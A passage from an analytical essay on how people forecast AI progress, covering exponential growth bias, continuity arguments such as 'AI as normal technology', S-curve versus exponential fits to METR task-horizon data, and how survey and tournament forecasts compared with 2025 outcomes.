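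The bias is therefore real and extends beyond laboratory puzzles, but it doesn't make people picture the future as the present. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene had 521 people continue the trends in scatterplots. The participants were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line, but often went too low when it was exponential. Even the person who answers 400 in the pollution example expects the index to more than double. Someone with this bias should imagine far better machines in 2046 than today's, but underestimate the improvement.

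The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness." That could be right for a few people who follow the measurements. But people can't extrapolate a series badly unless they have one in mind, and most of those who dismissed language models probably didn't. They had tried a chatbot, or heard from someone who had, and thought it was silly. The explanation also assumes that whatever people were trying to predict about AI was improving exponentially.

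### Two experiments about AI

Nathan Meikle, a business professor at the University of Kansas, has tested the connection with AI more directly. His doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), proposed that people might misjudge fast progress because of exponential growth bias or motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true, and it could lead people to reject a future in which machines outdo them.

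He illustrates the growth bias with a disease that starts with one person and doubles its total cases every day. On day 27 it has infected fewer than 1% of the world's 7.5 billion people, but a week later it has infected everyone. Someone who saw almost nobody ill on day 27 would be badly misled.

Meikle's other example shows that the bias isn't inevitable. In 1990 biochemists set themselves 15 years to read the human genome, although they had read only a ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that speed the job would have taken thousands of years. They finished in 13, which is how long it would have taken if the amount they read had doubled every year. They needed only a growth rate and some arithmetic to make the plan. According to Meikle, the scientists had correctly predicted how fast computing would improve.

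Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) describes two experiments on these ideas. According to a University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, the participants were "several hundred" people in the United States. The release reports that exponential growth bias led people to underestimate AI's capabilities. It also reports that people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. The release doesn't give the exact sample sizes or the size of the effects, so on its own it is evidence that the biases exist, but not that they are large.

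Researchers also can't yet check the answers in such experiments, because the questions are about AI and people decades from now. They can only look for contradictions, as when someone predicts fast growth in computing and then denies what seems to follow. That denial may be wishful thinking. But a person can consistently expect computers to become a million times faster and doubt that speed will make them cleverer than people, so whether she is biased depends on her reasons for doubting it.

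One sample question asked people to imagine that in 20 years AI is as intelligent as humans, and to say how positive they felt about it. Their answers would show whether they liked that future. To find motivated reasoning, the researchers would also need to know whether people who disliked it thought it less likely than others did, given the same evidence. Wishes can also distort judgement in the other direction. An investor with all her savings in AI companies has a strong motive to think progress will be fast.

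An error in the release shows how hard it is to picture repeated doubling. Meikle asks whether people would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and the release gives the penny's final value as "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. Reaching $184 billion takes only about 44 doublings. The error was most likely a mix-up over the names of large numbers, but it is easy to miss because $184 billion already sounds like a lot to get from a penny.

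### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

The woman's 2046 office has a more ordinary explanation than most of these. She changed one thing and kept everything else as it was.

French artists did the same around 1900 in a series of pictures of the year 2000. In one, a teacher drops books into a machine that feeds them through wires into his pupils' heads. But a boy turns the machine with a hand crank, and the pupils sit at rows of desks in a classroom of 1900. The artist had imagined an extraordinary invention but hadn't asked what else it would change, such as whether children who learned by wire would still go to school.

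Changing one thing is also a good method, and Karnofsky's Duplicator depends on it, but it is a mistake to treat the result as a forecast. "If my assistant could do my job and nothing else changed, the firm would have two of us" is a reasonable conditional claim. It is little help in predicting 2046, because plenty else will have changed by then.

Some of those changes will have nothing to do with AI, since twenty years is long enough for a couple of recessions and a rewrite of the insurance laws. Others will come from the machine. If the woman has one, so do her competitors and the customers who file claims. A customer's machine might argue with the insurer's machine about a broken window for as long as both sides were willing to pay to run them.

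People who imagine human-level machines appearing in today's world leave out what happens before those machines arrive. If they arrive in 2040, the world will have had fourteen more years of weaker ones. By then, a firm may have dismissed half its writers, or the government may have passed a law about who signs its reports.

The same error can make the future look too frightening, as when someone imagines an AI of 2040 breaking into today's computers and concludes that nothing could stop it. By 2040, defenders would have had the AI of 2039 to help them find the holes in their systems. They might still lose, but the AI would face different defenses from today's.

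Suppose the woman lists ten features of her office, such as her job, her desk, her boss and the law on who signs reports, and gives each an 80% chance of being the same in 2046. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them stay the same is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Her picture is therefore probably wrong, even though "the same" was the best guess for each feature. Jarrett found this problem with the personality questionnaires, where someone can expect change and still have no better single guess than "the same".

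She can't fix the picture by adding an arbitrary change. The chance that only her boss will have gone is 0.2 × 0.8^9, which is less than 3%. "Everything stays the same" is still the most likely single picture, although she should expect two of the ten features to change.

But the ten features aren't independent. Her desk, her boss and the report she has to sign depend largely on the firm still needing people to write reports, and the machine she has imagined can write them.

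## When expecting continuity is reasonable

Because the ten features depend on one another, the woman's picture of an unchanged office has more than an 11% chance of being right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her firm still needs people to write reports in 2046. If it does, each feature has a 95% chance of lasting, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Any one feature still has an 80% chance of staying the same, but the chance that all ten do is 0.7 × 0.95^10, or about 42%.

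So she can defend her picture if she can defend the 70%. Her best evidence is how rarely things change in a given year and how often predicted revolutions don't happen.

If an arrangement lasts fifty years, someone who predicts each January that it will survive the year is wrong only once. Few theories of revolution would do as well. But his forecasts are less useful than that record suggests, because his one mistake comes in the year when a correct forecast would have helped most. Small annual risks also add up, so something with a 99% chance of surviving each year has only an 82% chance of surviving twenty years.

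In Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (2015), the journalist Tom Vanderbilt recalls some revolutions that didn't happen. Flying cars never came. Moving walkways were supposed to transform cities, but they mostly carry standing people through airports at less than walking pace. These examples aren't a systematic count, and they are biased towards failures because people find failed predictions funny and collect them. Still, most readers could add a dozen more, and a low starting probability for any announced revolution seems right. That probability is only a starting point, and current evidence can outweigh it. If flying cars already made a tenth of all deliveries, people would judge their prospects by that rather than by old predictions.

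### Old machines and new customs

Old technologies also last much longer than histories of invention suggest. Vanderbilt takes several examples from the historian David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old*. The world got more power from coal at the start of the twenty-first century than in 1900, and steam mattered more in 1900 than in 1800. Horses contributed more to the Nazi conquests than the V2 rocket did. When Vanderbilt wrote, Amazon was experimenting with delivery drones while bicycle couriers delivered its same-day parcels in New York.

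These examples show that a new machine seldom replaces the old one quickly, but not that life around the old machine stays the same. The courier rides a nineteenth-century invention, but his customer ordered the parcel over the internet from a company that has put many shops out of business. The woman's desk might also survive but be used for somebody else's work.

Futurists often make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how much new devices will change life. Vanderbilt thinks this is because people notice what varies, so they notice phones more than water, though they depend more on water. The same futurists miss changes in how people behave. A 1960s film about the office of the future predicted fax machines and similar devices reasonably well, but its office had no women.

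Pictures of self-driving cars from the 1950s showed families playing board games while travelling, but Vanderbilt suspects people will use the time to work. In 1917 a conference of American health boards wanted an adequate supply of spittoons in every train carriage. Spittoons later vanished because people stopped spitting, not because a better spittoon replaced them. Even when a machine changes behaviour, the change can be surprising. Washing machines could have freed middle-class women for other things, but at first many of these women took over work their servants had done.

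These examples were all chosen in hindsight, so they can't show which error is more common, but they do show that one person can make both at once. A forecaster who expects too much change in machines and too little in customs won't improve by expecting more or less change overall.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for continuity in AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will have transformative effects, but over decades. The word "normal" makes their view sound more sceptical than it is. They compare AI with electricity, and their argument doesn't depend on AI's abilities levelling off.

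Their argument depends on distinguishing between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications, which happen at different speeds. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits adoption into two stages and lists what slows each one. At the woman's insurance firm, the four stages might look like this.

| Stage | At the insurance firm | What slows it |
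|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory trains a model that can write a good report | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Product | A software company builds a tool that reads claim files and writes reports | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Some of the writers start using the tool | People have to learn how to use it safely |
| Adaptation | The firm reorganises, and the regulator decides who may sign | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

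Better models speed up the first stage and help with the second, but they do less for the last two. As with electricity in factories, the internet took a few decades to become part of most office work. Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Once AI has learned what it can from text on the internet, it has to learn by doing, and it can do only what people already trust it to do. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

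Adoption can look fast if one counts users. In Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it accounts for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. These figures are now old for this field, but people can use a tool without reorganising their work around it, which is a good reason to distrust counts of users.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more of people's work to be control of AI, which includes specifying what machines should do and checking that they do it. Narayanan compares this to the industrial revolution, which also redefined almost all work, and he summarizes his view as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." On this view, the woman could still have a job in 2046 without writing any reports. She would decide what the reports had to cover and deal with the claims the machine got wrong.

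He supports this with radiology, where official projections show employment growing for decades. He doesn't know of anything radiologists still do better than AI that would explain this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. That could help the woman if part of her job is to be a person customers can shout at.

### What the critics say

Scott Alexander's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Supporters of his view can cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months, and a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI.

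Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that deployment differs from diffusion, because a company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The doctors' survey counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. Only 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

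One explanation for why AI adoption feels so fast is that everyone gets a new ability on the same day and has to decide at once whether to use it. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper, tried it at a friend's house and bought a slow connection a few years later. The feeling of speed was first dismissed as a cognitive bias, but later attributed to this real difference.

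This reply is a good answer to the user counts but a weaker one to the possibility of new firms. An established insurer may need twenty years to reorganise, but a new one could start with no report writers and take its customers. The barriers are also lowest inside AI companies, which don't need an insurance regulator's permission to let a model write their code. Adoption could therefore be slow in most of the economy but very fast in the companies that build the next model.

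That matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Alexander was surprised that the original essay barely discussed it. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power are external, such as the need for a licence, so no improvement to its design can remove them. They also admit in a footnote that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. But because the framework assumes there is no discontinuity, it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

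In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but many true things are popular for the same reason. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better objection. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that such systems would be at least close to artificial general intelligence, and that "normal" is a strange word for a world that contains them.

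Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, because they say "normal" means only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. But if the woman's present job and a job supervising four hundred machines both count as normal, the word hardly helps her picture 2046.

*AI 2027* predicts that 2027 will be much like 2025. It gives no scenario for 2035 or 2045, because institutions and politics could lead to very different futures, and it compares the task to predicting electricity at the start of the industrial revolution. It also calls its view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so its forecast of gradual change assumes that people will keep insisting on licences, signatures and liability.

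### A constant level, rate or acceleration

Anyone who expects things to go on as they are has to say which things. For an economy with an output of 100 that has been growing by 2% a year, "more of the same" could mean that output stays at 100, that growth stays at 2%, or that the growth rate keeps rising as it has in the past. In the last column below, the growth rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each year.

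| Years from now | Same output | Same growth rate | Same acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 149 | 179 |
| 50 | 100 | 269 | 878 |
| 100 | 100 | 724 | About 80,000 |

Someone might call any of the three results normal after twenty years, but after a century they describe different worlds, even though each continues something from the present.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky thinks that almost all news and analysis assumes "Business As Usual", in which the economy keeps growing by a few per cent a year. Output since 1950 makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and it seems natural to extend it, but the line gets steeper and steeper when the chart starts in 5000 BC. Growth this fast is only a couple of centuries old, and would have been astonishing for most of history.

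He then works out how long it could last. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it is

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its original size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light. People would therefore need to get several times the output of today's entire world economy from every atom. Growth at the present rate has to end some day, probably within a period shorter than the history of farming.

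Some readers objected that value can grow without using more matter, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach this level in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be another 20 billion times larger. He says this doesn't prove that such growth is impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a two-century-old trend to last another hundred centuries.

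The argument succeeds, but it doesn't establish when growth will end. It is consistent with growth stopping in 2050 or in the year 9000. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in this one would be about 1.2%. The argument also doesn't establish how growth will end. Karnofsky considers stagnation, collapse and an explosion, in which growth speeds up until it reaches the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years. Growth could also fade so slowly that no generation noticed.

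Karnofsky compares the world to a plane accelerating down a runway while the passengers discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable. If the plane kept its present speed, the runway would last another 8,200 years, and it would be reasonable to discuss seatbelts. His alarm depends on the acceleration, and his case for that depends on the longer historical record and the argument about copied minds.

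### Breaks in the record

The longer record may not show smooth acceleration either. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods of steady growth, which he called modes, separated by breaks. The modes in his preferred version are listed below, with the growth of the largest animal brains added for comparison.

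| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

For thousands of years, a farmer who expected his grandchildren to live much as he did was right, but by the Industrial Revolution he would have been badly wrong. If economic growth sped up again by about as much as it did in one of the three earlier speed-ups, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

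The chance of a break depends on how one measures the wait. Two breaks in about 7,000 years is roughly 3% a century, which favours the woman's view. But Hanson measures the wait by economic growth. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It had already doubled more than nine times under industry when he wrote, so by this measure a new mode was overdue, and his method gave 1976 and 1996 as sample dates for it. A simpler version of the model gave 1963, 2032 and 2066.

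The preferred version also overestimates recent growth. It puts 2020 halfway through the change from farming to industry, where the two modes have equal weight. That implies world growth of about 5.5% a year, but the real figure has been closer to 3%. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is appropriately cautious given how few earlier breaks there are to learn from.

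Hanson also fitted the same data with a hyperbolic curve, in which growth speeds up smoothly until output becomes infinite. The curve fit worse than his own models, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%, and its output became infinite in 2004. A newer curve by the researcher David Roodman, which Karnofsky cites, reaches infinite output later this century. Karnofsky reads this as a sign that growth will become as fast as physical limits allow.

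The early data are very poor because they come mostly from guesses about prehistoric populations. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* adds that a curve means little unless someone also specifies how the data may deviate from it, because otherwise any curve could be said to fit.

### Two curves through the same points

Measurements of AI are much better than estimates of Stone Age output, but they cover only a few years, and people still disagree about which earlier trend they continue.

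Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, that people were repeating a mistake from early 2020, when they looked at the small number of coronavirus cases and ignored how fast it was doubling. They were now concluding from chatbots' mistakes that AI would never do serious work. He extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He thought it would be very surprising if such steady progress suddenly stopped.

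The pandemic is an awkward example for him, because epidemics don't grow exponentially for long. They run out of people to infect, so the total number of cases follows an S-curve.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their S-curve had an error of 27 by their measure, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

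That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as they acknowledge. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes, which counts an error of a factor of two equally for weak and strong models. They then scored both curves in minutes. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable number, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They conclude that a plateau is plausible and that the data alone can't rule out either view.

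The mathematics explains why. One form of S-curve is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where h is the task length at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date of the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost exactly

h(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − m))

which is exponential growth. Early data can reveal r, but they can't separate K from m. If task length doubles every seven months, then a curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection point seven months later looks the same at the start.

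An S-curve falls well below an exponential only as it nears its inflection point. It is 11% below three doubling times before that point, 33% below one doubling time before, and 50% below at the point itself. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours, with a range from about one hour to four and a half. With errors that large, we would need results from several models in a row to detect even a 50% shortfall.

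An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. By METR's estimates at the time, the best models of mid-2025 managed tasks of a little under two hours, so this curve's ceiling would be between three and four hours. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month the paper came out, reached about 12 hours, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised recent estimates, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

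So that particular S-curve no longer fits the data. Neither does the exponential it competed with, because task lengths have since doubled much faster than every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly three and a half months. Supporters of an exponential can adjust by shortening the doubling time, and supporters of an S-curve can move the inflection point later and raise the ceiling.

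Asking what causes the growth helps more. Ge and colleagues treat a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that when several such curves follow one another and multiply, the result can look exponential until the last one flattens. On their estimates, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, rapid growth would need another breakthrough as large as reasoning. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) gives a related reason to expect a slowdown. Companies have expanded reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning, very quickly because it began as a small part of their spending on computing. Once it is a sizable part, it can't grow much faster than the total.

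Breakthroughs have been common in AI over the past decade, so the woman shouldn't assume that the last one has happened. But the case for a trend weakens the further someone extends it. Schrittwieser needed his to hold for less than a year, and over that period an exponential and many S-curves would have given similar forecasts. Foxphilip notes that if the trend continued, it would reach year-long tasks in 2031. By then the two curves could differ enormously.

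Even the shape of the curve depends on the units. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no known scale measures AI's ability in equal intervals, so stretching the vertical axis can turn one kind of curve into another. Suppose a machine works through a task in steps, each step succeeds with the same probability, and one failure ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time then grows as follows.

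| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

The left column levels off, while the right column doubles with each row. If the machine at the woman's firm improved like this, a colleague who checked single sentences would see almost no progress after the first version, but a manager who wanted whole reports without a mistake would see it get twice as good with each new version.

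## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Several curves can fit the same past, but anyone can check a forecast once its date has arrived. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to give some idea of whether forecasters really do expect the future to be too much like the present.

One way to test whether forecasters project the present onto the future is to compare each forecast with two that take no skill, one that repeats today's value and one that continues the recent trend. This is a better test than looking at one forecast that turned out too low, because even a good forecaster will often be too low. Forecasters who project the present should be less accurate than the trend because they stayed too close to today's value. Those whose forecasts are less accurate than simply repeating today's value have usually expected too much.

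The direction of an error is easy to measure:

share of the change foreseen = (forecast − start) / (outcome − start)

Suppose the woman with the better assistant works at a firm with 40 report writers. She predicts it will have 30 in five years, but it ends up with 20. She foresaw half of the change, so her forecast scores 50%. A forecast of no change scores 0%, a perfect one scores 100%, and one that predicts too much change scores more than 100%.

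Comparing forecasts with an extrapolation of the trend isn't always fair. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Someone also has to choose which trend to extrapolate.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed people about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised the answers of 421 people, and Epoch AI reviewed how accurate the forecasts were after the year ended.

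These people were far from a random sample, as most had come through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They should be among the people least likely to picture the future as the present.

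| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
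| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that everyone starts with, and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution.)

A forecast of no change did much worse than the forecasters on all five benchmarks. The forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. So they had only a slight tendency to expect too little progress.

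The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. The combined forecast was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other.

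On Cybench, part of the error came from the survey itself. The survey listed the best score as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the forecasters had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72% and missed by half as much. Many were also wrong about what AI companies would publish, as distinct from what the machines could do. They thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny.

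The best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year. Another twelve months would have taken it to about 43% if it had kept gaining the same number of points per month, or about 69% if it had kept doubling at the same speed. The forecasters' 60% lies between the two. The comparison is rough because the people who maintain OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

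Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the trend more carefully for three of the benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a few weeks after the survey closed. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. They extended the line to estimate the best rating in January 2026, then used an S-curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. On older data, the method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

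The trend gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, assuming that people worked to get the best out of each model. Both were slightly closer to the outcome than the survey's medians. On RE-Bench, the trend gave only 0.73, and the survey's forecasters were much closer. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their projections might be too low, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models from before OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and they expected that reasoning might speed up progress. They also had no RE-Bench results from anyone who had worked hard to get good scores. The survey's more optimistic forecasters had specifically mentioned reasoning models, so they anticipated a change that the trend didn't reflect.

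### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people were much worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so they foresaw 44% of the increase.

The forecasters' written reasons suggest that they underestimated revenue by trusting its past growth rate, rather than by projecting the present. Epoch AI found that many had assumed revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date; the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Even threefold growth from there would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. A forecast of no change would have been much further off.

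On public opinion, the survey respondents made the opposite mistake and predicted too much change. They were asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been around 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. A few respondents had predicted over 5%, partly because they expected job losses to alarm the public.

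They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise to "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened. But OpenAI changed its categories in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had thought the question would be impossible to settle, so it is a poor test of how well people forecast.

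Some people gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. Between 70% and 87% did for the five benchmarks, which is quite good, but 58% did for revenue.

People who expected machines to outdo everyone by 2030 were slightly less accurate in forecasting benchmark results than people who expected this later, though the difference could easily be chance. A person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are little help in predicting when machines will be able to replace people.

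### Forecasters who expected less

An earlier group had been much more sceptical. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have exceptional records of accuracy, and most of them finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the group did on the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

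| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four events happened, which is stronger evidence than a single unlikely event would be. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about one chance in 32,000 of this, but that assumes the events were independent, and they weren't, because better models helped with all of them. Still, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. They could have been that unlucky, but it is more likely that they expected too little progress.

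The tournament doesn't show that people generally expect too little progress, though. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. If people simply pictured the future as the present, their hydrogen forecasts should have been too cautious as well.

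The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters with two simple predictions on the settled questions: that nothing would change, and that the existing trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change prediction and none that it beat the trend. Across a wide range of subjects, it was hard to improve on the assumption that things would carry on as before, but AI was one of the subjects where that assumption failed.

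The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

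A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the result may not mean five years of progress in a few weeks, as it seems to. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

The panel's more recent forecasts are more informative, because METR's time horizon has a longer record. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

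The experts expected substantial growth. A quantity that starts at 1.5 hours in April and doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours at the end of December, the figure the experts gave. Seven months was METR's original estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of four and a half months, closer to the recent pace, the answer would have been about five and a half hours. Whatever method the experts used, their forecast looks like an extension of the old trend, made after progress had sped up.

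Their longer forecasts are harder to explain in this way. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, or less than nine months even at the old rate. The experts must therefore expect progress to slow sharply after 2026. They may be right, but it is too early to tell.

### Forecasters who expected more

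*AI 2027* is a scenario that includes dated numbers so that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months. The scenario clearly predicted too much change, but a forecast of no change would have been further off.

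The grade is low partly because the AI Futures Project corrected the scenario's starting point. In a reply to a reader, it said the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR's study showing that AI tools slowed programmers down hadn't come out yet. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. So part of the mistake was about the present, and the forecasters could have made it without any false idea about the future.

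In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of even what *AI 2027* had predicted.

Forecasts for later decades can change without anyone having been wrong. The forecasting site Metaculus combines many people's estimates of when general AI will arrive, and at times the combined date has moved later. Such a move is only a revision, because the date hasn't come, though some commentators treat it as a failed prediction. The same applies when forecasters come to expect more from AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the superforecasters think their earlier answers were too low.

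### Growth after the machines arrive

Apart from the early superforecasters, people have done worse at predicting what AI will change than what it will be able to do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues separated the two questions by asking people to suppose that very capable machines exist and then forecast the American economy.

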